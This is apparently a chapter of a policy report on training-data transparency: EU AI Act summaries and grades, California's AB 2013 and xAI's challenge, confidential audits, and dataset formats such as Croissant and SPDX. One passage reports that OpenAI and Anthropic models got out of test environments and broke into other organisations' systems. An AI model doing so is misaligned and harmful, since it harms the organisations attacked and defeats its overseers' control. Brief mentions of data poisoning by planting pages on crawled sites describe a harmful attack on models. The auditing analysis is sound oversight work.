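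| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The prospect of a fine seems to have had less effect on quality. OpenAI's six graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, all received the same two grades, and every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document ranks last. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows all laws on personal information. However, Microsoft didn't present the document as an AI Act summary, and the evaluators weren't sure the company meant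 it as one.

A company worth hundreds of billions could surely write as good a summary as a small French or Swiss team can. But the task is somewhat easier for several of the small teams because they train only on public or licensed data, so they have fewer fields to fill in and less reason to fear a lawsuit over their answers.

In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company for which the Lab could find a summary. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek also had summaries by December. Moonshot, which announced that it had removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, still didn't have one.

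### What goes wrong in the summaries

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) sets out the AI Accountability Lab's main complaints, most of which would matter as much to a safety auditor as to a copyright holder.

The summaries are hard to find. Under the Commission's notice, providers should display a summary clearly on their website and include it wherever people can download the model. Yet the evaluators report finding some by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

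Even after finding a summary, a reader may not be able to tell which model it describes. Google published a single document for a whole family of models, although the Lab considers that Google trained those models in significantly different ways. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be allowed if Sol is a version of Luna, but an outsider can't tell whether it is. Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model, and these often differ in important ways.

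Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which of its archives they used. An auditor who knew the archive could download it and search it for dangerous or illegal pages. With only the name, the auditor would have to search more than a decade of crawls and would still not know which pages the provider had used.

As of August, no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly requires the list. Some, including Mistral, also didn't name their crawlers. A site owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't block it by name in robots.txt, so this omission also weakens the opt-out.

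A completed field can still be worthless because of its wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether it used them or not. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves open when the rest was collected. An auditor would rely on this field to show that a model hadn't seen a new test. xAI's summary for its chatbot Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material in the section on illegal content.

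The evaluators had graded summaries from four providers by January. Only the Swiss team behind Apertus had replied by the time the evaluators wrote up their results. It accepted the problems they had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary, for Apertus 1.5, received a slightly lower transparency grade, B+ instead of A.

### Reading one summary as an auditor

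Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, is a fair test because it is a good-faith effort with ordinary mistakes. It follows the template closely, but the evaluators found its interactive web page hard to export. Blankvoort and colleagues' scorecard has no follow-up answers to grade in the sections on private data, crawling and user data. This suggests that Hugging Face answered "no" in all three, leaving public datasets and synthetic data as the disclosed sources.

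The section on public datasets scored 96 per cent for transparency and 100 per cent for usefulness. It is the most valuable section for an auditor, who can follow its links, download the datasets and run checks that no summary could contain. An authorised body could compare the images or files in a dataset with lists of known illegal ones. A biologist could search the text for papers on making viruses more transmissible. If a listed dataset records the address and date of every page, as FineWeb does, the auditor could also look for pages from a site that somebody is known to have poisoned.

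All of this would show what the public datasets contain, but not exactly what the model learned from. Hugging Face might have filtered the datasets further, or repeated some parts and dropped others, and the template doesn't require it to give the proportions. An auditor who found ten alarming papers in a listed dataset would know that the model could have been trained on them. If the auditor found none, the model might still have learned about viruses from a dataset too small to require listing.

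The summary fails in its synthetic-data section. The template has separate fields for generating models that are on the market and those that aren't. Hugging Face left out the first field and put its information in the second. The section scored 60 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness. A human reader can probably work out what happened, but software comparing a hundred summaries would find no entry for models on the market and might well report that Hugging Face had used none.

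Hugging Face describes SmolLM3-3B as a modification of an earlier model, but the summary gives no details of that model's training. The evaluators assumed that the earlier model came out before August 2025, in which case its own summary isn't due until August 2027, and they didn't mark Hugging Face down for the gap. The gap is serious for an auditor because whatever the earlier model learned, including any dangerous knowledge, presumably carried over into the new one. The auditor also can't tell whether the models that wrote the synthetic data share an ancestor with SmolLM3-3B, and subliminal learning seems to depend on a shared ancestor.

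An auditor could conclude that Hugging Face names most of its public data, inspect that data independently, and, with some research, list the models that generated the synthetic data. The auditor could not conclude that the model lacks any particular kind of knowledge, because the summary provides no evidence that the three "no" answers are true or that the earlier model's data is clean.

An auditor could check far less with a summary from one of the largest developers. These companies' most important sources tend to be their own crawls, licensed archives and user data, none of which an auditor can download. When such a company ticks "yes" and leaves out the list of domains, the auditor has nothing further to check.

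### California's AB 2013

California passed its Training Data Transparency Act, AB 2013, in September 2024. Before a developer makes a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians, it must post a summary of the training data on its own website. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. It has no exemption for small companies, but it exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

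*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the law lists. The developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state roughly how many data points there are and of what kinds. It must disclose whether it bought or licensed any of the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information. It must also state how and why it cleaned or processed the data, when it collected and first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

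On paper, California's item on data cleaning is more useful to a safety auditor than anything in the EU template. A developer that has filtered out virology papers has processed its data for a purpose, and on a natural reading of the item it should disclose this. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so one vague sentence about filtering may be enough.

That phrase was a concession to industry groups. The original bill, according to Shen and colleagues, would have required developers to provide "a description" of their data. Industry groups objected that the terms were vague and that disclosure would reveal valuable secrets. The legislature then weakened the wording, allowed ranges in place of exact numbers, and narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI. Supporters had argued that Californians need to know about the data behind AI products to choose sensibly between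 them, but the law that passed gives them little to compare.

The companies' first summaries confirm this. OpenAI's names only broad sources and says the company began collecting data around 2018, but a start date is less useful than an end date to anyone worried about leaked tests. Anthropic attempts every item in its summary, which is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's and includes some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues still judge none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

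### Who would notice a false summary?

Shen and colleagues use "enforcement gap" to mean the distance between the disclosures a law requires and the means of ensuring that companies make them accurately. They separate the problem of making companies publish from the problem of checking whether what they publish is true.

The EU is well ahead of California on publishing. It has a template and a regulator with a clear mandate and the power to impose large fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. California's AB 2013 has no template, does not designate an enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. It would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The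 total would depend on how a court counts violations. The state's Justice Department has at least asked for money to monitor compliance.

Private citizens can sue under the same law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. An illustrator would have to show that she lost money because a company failed to mention her drawings, and losses from the training itself wouldn't count. If she won, she could get only an injunction or restitution. Shen and colleagues expect people in her position to sue for copyright infringement instead.

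Neither the EU nor California does much to check whether a summary is true. American food labels are a useful comparison. Three federal agencies share responsibility for them under at least six statutes. Federal law gives competitors, but not consumers, the right to sue over a misleading label. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink that it said was misleadingly marketed as pomegranate juice, while regulators were investigating POM's own claims about preventing disease.

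Competitors have the expertise to check summaries of AI training data and an interest in exposing one another, but they can't test a rival's claims as directly as POM could, by buying a bottle of its rival's juice and having a laboratory analyse it. An AI company that doubts a rival's summary can only test the finished model, and even if the model reproduces a paragraph from a novel, the paragraph may have come from any of the many websites that quote it. The company raising the doubt may also prefer to avoid a dispute that could lead to questions about its own training data.

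Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers give the job to one agency with enough money and proportionate penalties, and that they avoid requiring disclosures that nobody can verify. They also think disclosure laws should equip intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can make sense of documents that ordinary consumers won't read. The AI Accountability Lab, a good example of such an intermediary, found the missing summaries and the evasive wording without any special access. However, it couldn't catch a company from outside if that company had filled in every field with untrue answers.

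### xAI's challenge

At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General to stop AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal secrets. It also argues that requiring it to describe its data compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts, and that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must write.

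On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, and that xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its argument that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", and that the judge himself had found this insufficient. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary worded about as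 broadly as OpenAI's.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to undermine other AI transparency rules across the United States.

Two AI policy and safety groups and several prominent researchers have asked the court to uphold AB 2013. Some of their concerns are close to a safety auditor's. They argue, in a brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material and benchmark contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training set. They are right, but a high-level summary can conceal these too, as it would have in LAION's case.

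xAI's point about trade secrets deserves a more careful answer than the company's rhetoric might invite. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. For an unusual source, such as a specialist archive that nobody else has thought of licensing, this is plausible. For the ordinary contents of a summary it isn't, since every large developer trains on web pages, licensed text and synthetic data, and every competitor knows it. California's lawyers reply that xAI has not identified one specific secret that the law would force it to publish.

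They also stress that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions. This argument may well win the case, but if the law survives because it demands so little, the state will find it harder to insist on more detail later. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. An auditor would want that power to extend at least to the filter settings and the proportions of the training mix, the details that companies have the best reasons to keep from their competitors.

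## Confidential disclosure to regulators and safety auditors

A developer that won't publish its filter settings might still show them to a non-competitor who has promised to keep them secret. Alongside the public summary, the AI Act creates a confidential channel for disclosure to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but most safety auditors have no right to use it.

### What a provider writes down for the AI Office

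Under Article 53(1)(a) of the Act, a provider must keep technical documentation about its model and hand it over on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The documentation must include the training data's type and origin, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and how the provider detects unsuitable sources. The same requirements apply to testing and validation data, which the public summary doesn't cover.

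The Code of Practice turns the annex into a Model Documentation Form. Providers pick one of three size ranges for the public summary, but on this form they give the AI Office a rounded figure and describe their data processing in a few paragraphs. The form's examples of unsuitable material include illegal content, child sexual abuse material and unlawfully processed personal data, but not papers on making viruses more transmissible. The list isn't exhaustive, so a provider that filtered its biology texts should probably say so, but one that filtered nothing could omit the subject without writing anything false.

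Even a conscientious answer on the form would give less than O'Brien and colleagues wanted from developers that filter their data. It would explain the filtering method and perhaps the amount removed, but an auditor could not use it to search the remaining text for papers the filter had missed. Signatories of the Code keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release, so the description may well be kept longer than the data.

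Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version, defined in Annex XII, which still covers the type and origin of the data and the curation methods. A Danish firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model is therefore entitled to ask how the developer filtered its data, but a university virologist is not. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

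Article 78 obliges everyone who handles this material to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules are sensible for a regulator, but they prevent the AI Office from building a library of training-data records that outside auditors could consult.

### What the Commission can demand

If the Commission doubted a provider's statement that it had removed virology papers before training, it would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

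Article 91 lets the Commission request the Annex XI documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply can itself be an infringement, and the Act's maximum fine also applies to it. Providers therefore risk more by answering a formal request evasively than by being vague in a public summary.

If the replies are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The access it lists includes the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, but training data is not listed.

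The list in Article 92 is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that it needs to see the data to evaluate a claim about removed knowledge. The provider could reply that Article 92 grants access to a model, which doesn't include its dataset. A request under Article 91 for filter logs, samples or search results looks safer, though calling the full dataset of several trillion tokens "information" would be a stretch.

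The Act is much clearer about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 74(12) entitles authorities to full access to the datasets used to train, validate and test these systems. A recent amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets the AI Office use this power too, by simple request or by formal decision. It is uncertain whether this right would cover the data used to train a general-purpose model built into a hiring tool.

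Two details of the evaluation rules would suit a data audit. The Commission can require a provider to stop logging the evaluators' access, so the provider wouldn't learn which papers they had searched for. The Commission also considers whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. That is a reasonable test of independence, but it could count against the most experienced evaluators, who gained their experience by working with the developers.

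The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and a formal request for documents restarts that period. Neither rule requires a provider to keep its training data for those five years.

The AI Office also needs people to read what it receives. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, puts the office's safety unit at just over 40 people, who also have to deal with cyberattacks, loss of control and everything else the Act counts as a systemic risk.

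### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A Commission spokesman said the requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that another spokesman said on 1 September that the questions mostly concerned safety and respect for copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

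The fullest account is second-hand. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a company blog post relaying Euractiv's reporting, describes questions about model theft, monitoring and external evaluators' access, as well as separate requests on copyright and training summaries.

Most of this comes from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said in a speech that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used"; Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the speech from Euronews. Commission spokesmen confirmed in general terms that the requests covered copyright and training. The report that they included questions about training summaries can be traced only to Euractiv. It isn't publicly known whether the AI Office asked anyone for filter logs, or for the lists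 of crawled domains that providers had left out of their summaries.

The follow-up has instead concerned incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, in which their models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

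In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. That report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Legal experts also doubt that the Act applies to incidents during internal testing.

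None of the reported follow-up concerns training data, so nobody yet knows whether the Commission will use Article 91 to test what a provider says about its data. A small office can reasonably put hacked companies ahead of unnamed datasets.

An employee's report may give the AI Office a reason to request a provider's logs. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure tool through which people who work with providers can report violations. For example, an engineer who knows that a provider's biology filter was switched off for half the training run can tell the AI Office which log to request.

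### What auditors have asked for

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, has contributed much to the case for giving independent auditors more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only prompt a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including its methods, code, documentation, internal test results and data.

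Their argument for the last kind is partly practical. An auditor who knows how a model was made can scrutinise the process and design better-aimed tests. For example, if a model refuses every question about a dangerous virus, an auditor can't easily tell from prompts alone whether the developer removed the knowledge or only trained the model not to reveal it. Fine-tuning the model would help to settle the question, as would a record of what was filtered out of the training data. Casper and colleagues expect developers to worry about leaks, and suggest remote access through controlled interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries.

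But data is only one item on their list, and they don't specify which records an auditor should get. Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit describe how much an auditor takes on trust, not which records the auditor should get. For the virology claim, an auditor at the lowest level might read the developer's description of its filter and interview the engineers. At a higher level, the auditor would search the stored data and compare the results with the logs. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need evidence that the stored data is the data the developer trained on. The need for such evidence is one reason to think Brundage and colleagues are right that the top levels aren't feasible yet.

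The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which applies to models with systemic risk, lists relevant training data as something evaluation teams should receive where this is appropriate to the risk and the method. But the provider first decides what is relevant and appropriate. Under the same chapter, signatories should use independent external evaluators in many cases. For evaluators who study a model after its release, the Code provides for access to the model's most capable versions, its written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards, but doesn't mention training data.

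Campaigners have other priorities too. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. It makes sense to start with these because they are easier to verify than a claim that several trillion tokens contain no dangerous biology. But a regulator that could verify only these would still have to take the virology claim on trust.

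### Reading the data under court supervision

American copyright lawyers have already had the kind of access that safety auditors want. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to leave their phones outside and could take notes but not copy the data.

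The New York Times and other newspapers had a different arrangement, in which they searched OpenAI's data for their articles on virtual machines that the company provided. In a November 2024 letter to the court, their lawyers wrote that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use them to show where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied erasing evidence and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

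Whoever was at fault, the newspapers lost a week's work because the other side controlled the machine. A safety auditor in the same position should insist on keeping an independent copy of the search programs and results, even if the training data stays on the developer's premises.

Compelled access can reveal facts that no public summary would. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A public summary might have included these books under a phrase like "publicly available text".

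The court precedents give less reason to expect fast or broad access. The lawyers could inspect OpenAI's training data because they had sued, their clients had a legal interest in particular works, and a judge could punish OpenAI for refusing. The newspapers also had a complete list of the articles to look for. A safety auditor usually has no such list and no judge to enforce a request.

### A verdict without the evidence

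In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, from which METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

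A confidential audit of training data would probably end as METR's assessment did, with a conclusion that readers can't check, even though that assessment covered a different subject. There are still reasons to give METR's conclusion some weight. METR disclosed that the best evidence was missing and didn't claim that the rest was enough. It also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which one wouldn't expect from an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic.

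This is far from proof, because the company chose to give METR access and could refuse next time. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it doesn't do so. The Commission's experts under Article 92 would be in a stronger position, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses them access.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies' first objection to disclosure is usually that it would reveal trade secrets. The objection is strong for the proportions of a training mix, but it applies more to publication than to audits. An auditor might still take the secret to a competitor, and the Commission's procedural rules address a similar risk. When a provider faces a possible fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the unredacted file but must not share it with the provider. If they take a job with that provider or a competitor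 within three years of the investigation's end, they have to tell the Commission. A comparable rule for safety auditors would add little burden, though it wouldn't prevent them from remembering the secret in a new job.

Privacy and security are better reasons to permanently withhold some material from the public. People's conversations with chatbots about their illnesses should not appear in a published dataset. A list of the virology papers that a filter removed would help a terrorist find dangerous research. Even harmless-looking details can be risky, because someone who knows which obscure sites a developer crawls every month could plant 250 poisoned pages there. An auditor can often avoid copying any of this material by searching it on the developer's machines and recording only the number of matches.

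The hardest problem is probably legal exposure. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so keeping a searchable catalogue of training data could cost a developer a great deal in court. An auditor's promise of confidentiality does not stop an American court from ordering the developer to produce what it prepared for the audit. Lawmakers could bar rightholders from using audit records in copyright suits. That would make developers more candid with auditors, but it would also let a company use a safety audit to conceal pirated books, and authors would be right to object. A narrower rule that protects only the auditor's own queries and notes seems easier to defend, because rightholders could still obtain every record they can obtain now.

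Confidential audits only partly address the objection that the public has little reason to trust a claim no outsider can test. If a competent auditor with no stake in the result has searched the data, the public has more reason to believe the developer. But an auditor working in confidence mainly answers the questions in the contract. Thiel found the illegal images that LAION's own filters had missed because the dataset was public and he didn't need permission to examine it.

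Confidential disclosure should not reduce what developers disclose publicly. Developers should publish the names of public datasets, the exact crawl archives and the date of the last collection, so that outsiders can use them to find problems. They can give the filter logs and the training text to auditors in confidence, provided that the auditors publish what they searched for, how much of the data they could access and what the developer withheld.

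## Machine-readable records of datasets

Somebody has to compare a developer's list of training data with other lists, whether the developer publishes it or shows it only to an auditor. Software could do much of this work if developers used a common format. Several formats already exist, though their designers mainly wanted to help people load data, respect licences and trace security flaws.

### Datasheets, and why prose isn't enough

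Makers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too, explaining why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and what it should be used for. FineWeb has a datasheet of this kind.

A full datasheet answers more than fifty questions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes writing datasheets for three popular datasets, then switching to a shorter format because the long one took too much work to use widely. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets in four repositories, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. Most of them explained how to use the data, but very few explained how it was produced, which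 an auditor would most want to know. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research suggesting that this may be because organisations have little incentive to write such documentation.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) argues from the difficulty software has with natural-language documentation. That difficulty has shrunk since 2024, and a language model can now answer questions about a datasheet, much as it can read an opt-out in a website's terms of use. The better argument for a structured format is that it exposes omissions. If a datasheet doesn't mention filtering, a reader can't tell whether the makers filtered nothing or forgot to record it. An empty field leaves the same doubt, but software can find ten thousand empty fields in seconds, and a format can require that they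 be filled in.

### A Croissant record, line by line

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, publishes Croissant, a format for describing datasets. Croissant builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The record below, for an imaginary dataset, combines the basic format with an extension for responsible AI. It leaves out several required lines, such as the dataset's web address.

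```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "open-papers-filtered",
  "creator": { "@type": "sc:Organization", "name": "Example Lab" },
  "datePublished": "2026-03-02",
  "license": { "@type": "sc:CreativeWork", "name": "CC BY 4.0" },
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "urn:dataset:open-papers" },
  "rai:dataCollectionTimeframe": ["2025-06-01", "2025-12-31"],
  "rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol": "Removed hazardous biology papers",
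  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": "Names of paper authors",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "papers.parquet",
    "sha256": "9f2c41..."
  }]
}
```

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every record to have a name, creator, publication date and licence. The creator here is the lab that compiled the dataset, not the scientists who wrote the papers. To rule out that a test leaked into the dataset, an auditor needs the date collection ended, here 31 December 2025, rather than the publication date, but the end date is optional.

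Croissant 1.1, published in January 2026, recommends using an existing W3C provenance vocabulary to record where data came from. The vocabulary's term `prov:wasDerivedFrom` points to the dataset that the lab started from. A dataset's makers can attach such links to the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one example from the specification, a record attributes a set of image labels to a particular version of a synthetic-data generator. An auditor tracing inherited traits could start from such a record.

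The next line, on preprocessing, is the only one about dangerous knowledge, and it contains only a sentence of prose. An auditor's software can display "Removed hazardous biology papers" but can't determine which filter the lab used, how strict it was or how many papers it removed.

The last line is a file's fingerprint, shortened here from 64 characters. If an auditor downloads the file and computes the same fingerprint, they have the version that the record describes. MLCommons strongly recommends fingerprints for datasets with version numbers but doesn't require them, and advises against them for files that are still changing. A fingerprint covers the whole file, so to find one known abuse image in an archive of a million pictures, an authorised body needs a separate fingerprint for each picture. Croissant can describe a table of these fingerprints, but the dataset's makers have to create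 it.

Google Research's *Croissant* announces a free software library that can validate records. Validation checks a record's form, not its accuracy, but even the form is easy to get wrong. The sample record that opens the specification lacks the required creator and publication date, and its fingerprints are half the proper length, matching an older, less secure kind.

A deeper problem is that programs can't rely on the text fields in the responsible-AI extension. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines twenty fields, and all but the collection period are text, even the number of human labels per item. It recommends set answers for the type of collection, such as "Web Scraping" or "Surveys", but its own samples for a set of satellite images and a set of chatbot conversations give the dataset's size in that field instead. A program sorting datasets by collection method would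 not get a usable value from either sample.

Croissant is much more precise about permissions. A hospital can use standard codes to restrict its scans to non-commercial research on Alzheimer's disease, and software can apply the restriction. These codes do much the same job as an opt-out signal. Developers have no comparable codes for reporting what they did to the data.

### SPDX links a dataset to a model

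A Croissant record describes a dataset but does not identify the models trained on it. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, can link the dataset to those models. It began as a format for software bills of materials, which list a product's components so that companies can check for faulty code. Version 3.0 added sets of fields, called profiles, for AI models and for datasets. CycloneDX, the main rival format, can also describe both.

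In SPDX, a developer writes one entry for the model and one for each dataset, then connects them with a `trainedOn` link for training data or a `testedOn` link for test data. The developer can also mark a set of links as complete or incomplete, or decline to say. This option appears in the draft of SPDX 3.0 that ISO, the international standards body, circulated in 2026. It may be the most valuable field in any of these formats for a safety auditor, because a developer that omits a dataset is merely being unhelpful unless it has also marked the list as complete, in which case it has made a false statement.

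The dataset profile has text fields for how the makers collected and processed the data, and a field with fixed answers for whether the data includes sensitive personal information. File fingerprints go in `verifiedUsing`, which is easy to forget. The SPDX technical team's own to-do list includes adding a fingerprint to its first sample dataset record.

According to SPDX's *Dataset* page, a record that conforms to the profile must give each dataset exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the dataset's makers state, and the concluded licence is the one the record's writer believes applies. The two can differ, for example if a dataset labelled as free to use turns out to contain scraped novels.

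Safety auditors could use this arrangement too. A developer would declare, for example, that its data contains no papers on making viruses more transmissible, and an auditor who had searched the data would record a conclusion next to that claim. Readers could then see which claims an auditor had checked and where the auditor disagreed.

*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the first release candidate of the new version, which has revised AI and dataset profiles and more information on provenance. It also has a Safety profile, which covers the documents that makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices need under their own safety standards, not dangerous knowledge in a language model. SPDX warns that features may still change before the final release.

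### Bills of materials for AI

Governments have taken an interest in these lists for cybersecurity reasons. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data because AI is software, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In July 2026 CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries updated the general guidance in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

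Two months earlier, on 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in collaboration with the European Commission, had published the minimum elements that a bill of materials for AI should contain. Ten of the fifty elements concern datasets, including a dataset's fingerprint, licence, sensitivity and provenance. Provenance covers the curation steps and the methods used to make synthetic data. A dataset's description can state whether the developer used it for pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation. In the part on models, developers should name any earlier model that they fine-tuned or distilled, which would help an auditor work out whether two models share a base.

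The guidance is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a file format. It recommends signing the list digitally so that readers can tell who wrote it and whether anyone has altered it since. For some elements, such as a model's fingerprint, it recommends marking missing values as unknown. This is good practice for safety disclosures too, because an auditor can follow up an admitted gap.

ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, lists faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit of a bill of materials. The working group cautions that a bill of materials provides this benefit only when combined with tools such as vulnerability scanners. For ordinary software, those tools can draw on public databases of known flaws. Datasets have few comparable resources beyond narrow ones such as the hash lists of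 abuse images. If there had been a public register of compromised datasets, a company that kept a bill of materials could have learned within hours of Thiel's report that one of its models had used LAION-5B.

### Which safety facts have a field

| Fact | Croissant with its extension | SPDX 3.0 | G7 elements (voluntary) | Use to a safety auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Creator required, provenance links optional | Supplier and collection process | Yes | Tracing poisoned or illegal data |
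| Licence | Required | Required, both declared and concluded | Yes | Little |
| Collection date | Optional date field | Only in text | No separate element | Ruling out leaks of newer tests |
| Processing | Optional text | Text | Part of provenance | Learning that a filter existed |
| Personal data | Optional text | Fixed answers | Part of sensitivity | Privacy questions only |
| File fingerprint | Optional | Optional | Yes | Confirming the exact version |
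| Training phase | Only in text on uses | Not in the `trainedOn` link | Part of the description | Locating a removal or a risk |
| Filter settings and what the filter removed | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated element | Checking a claim of removal |
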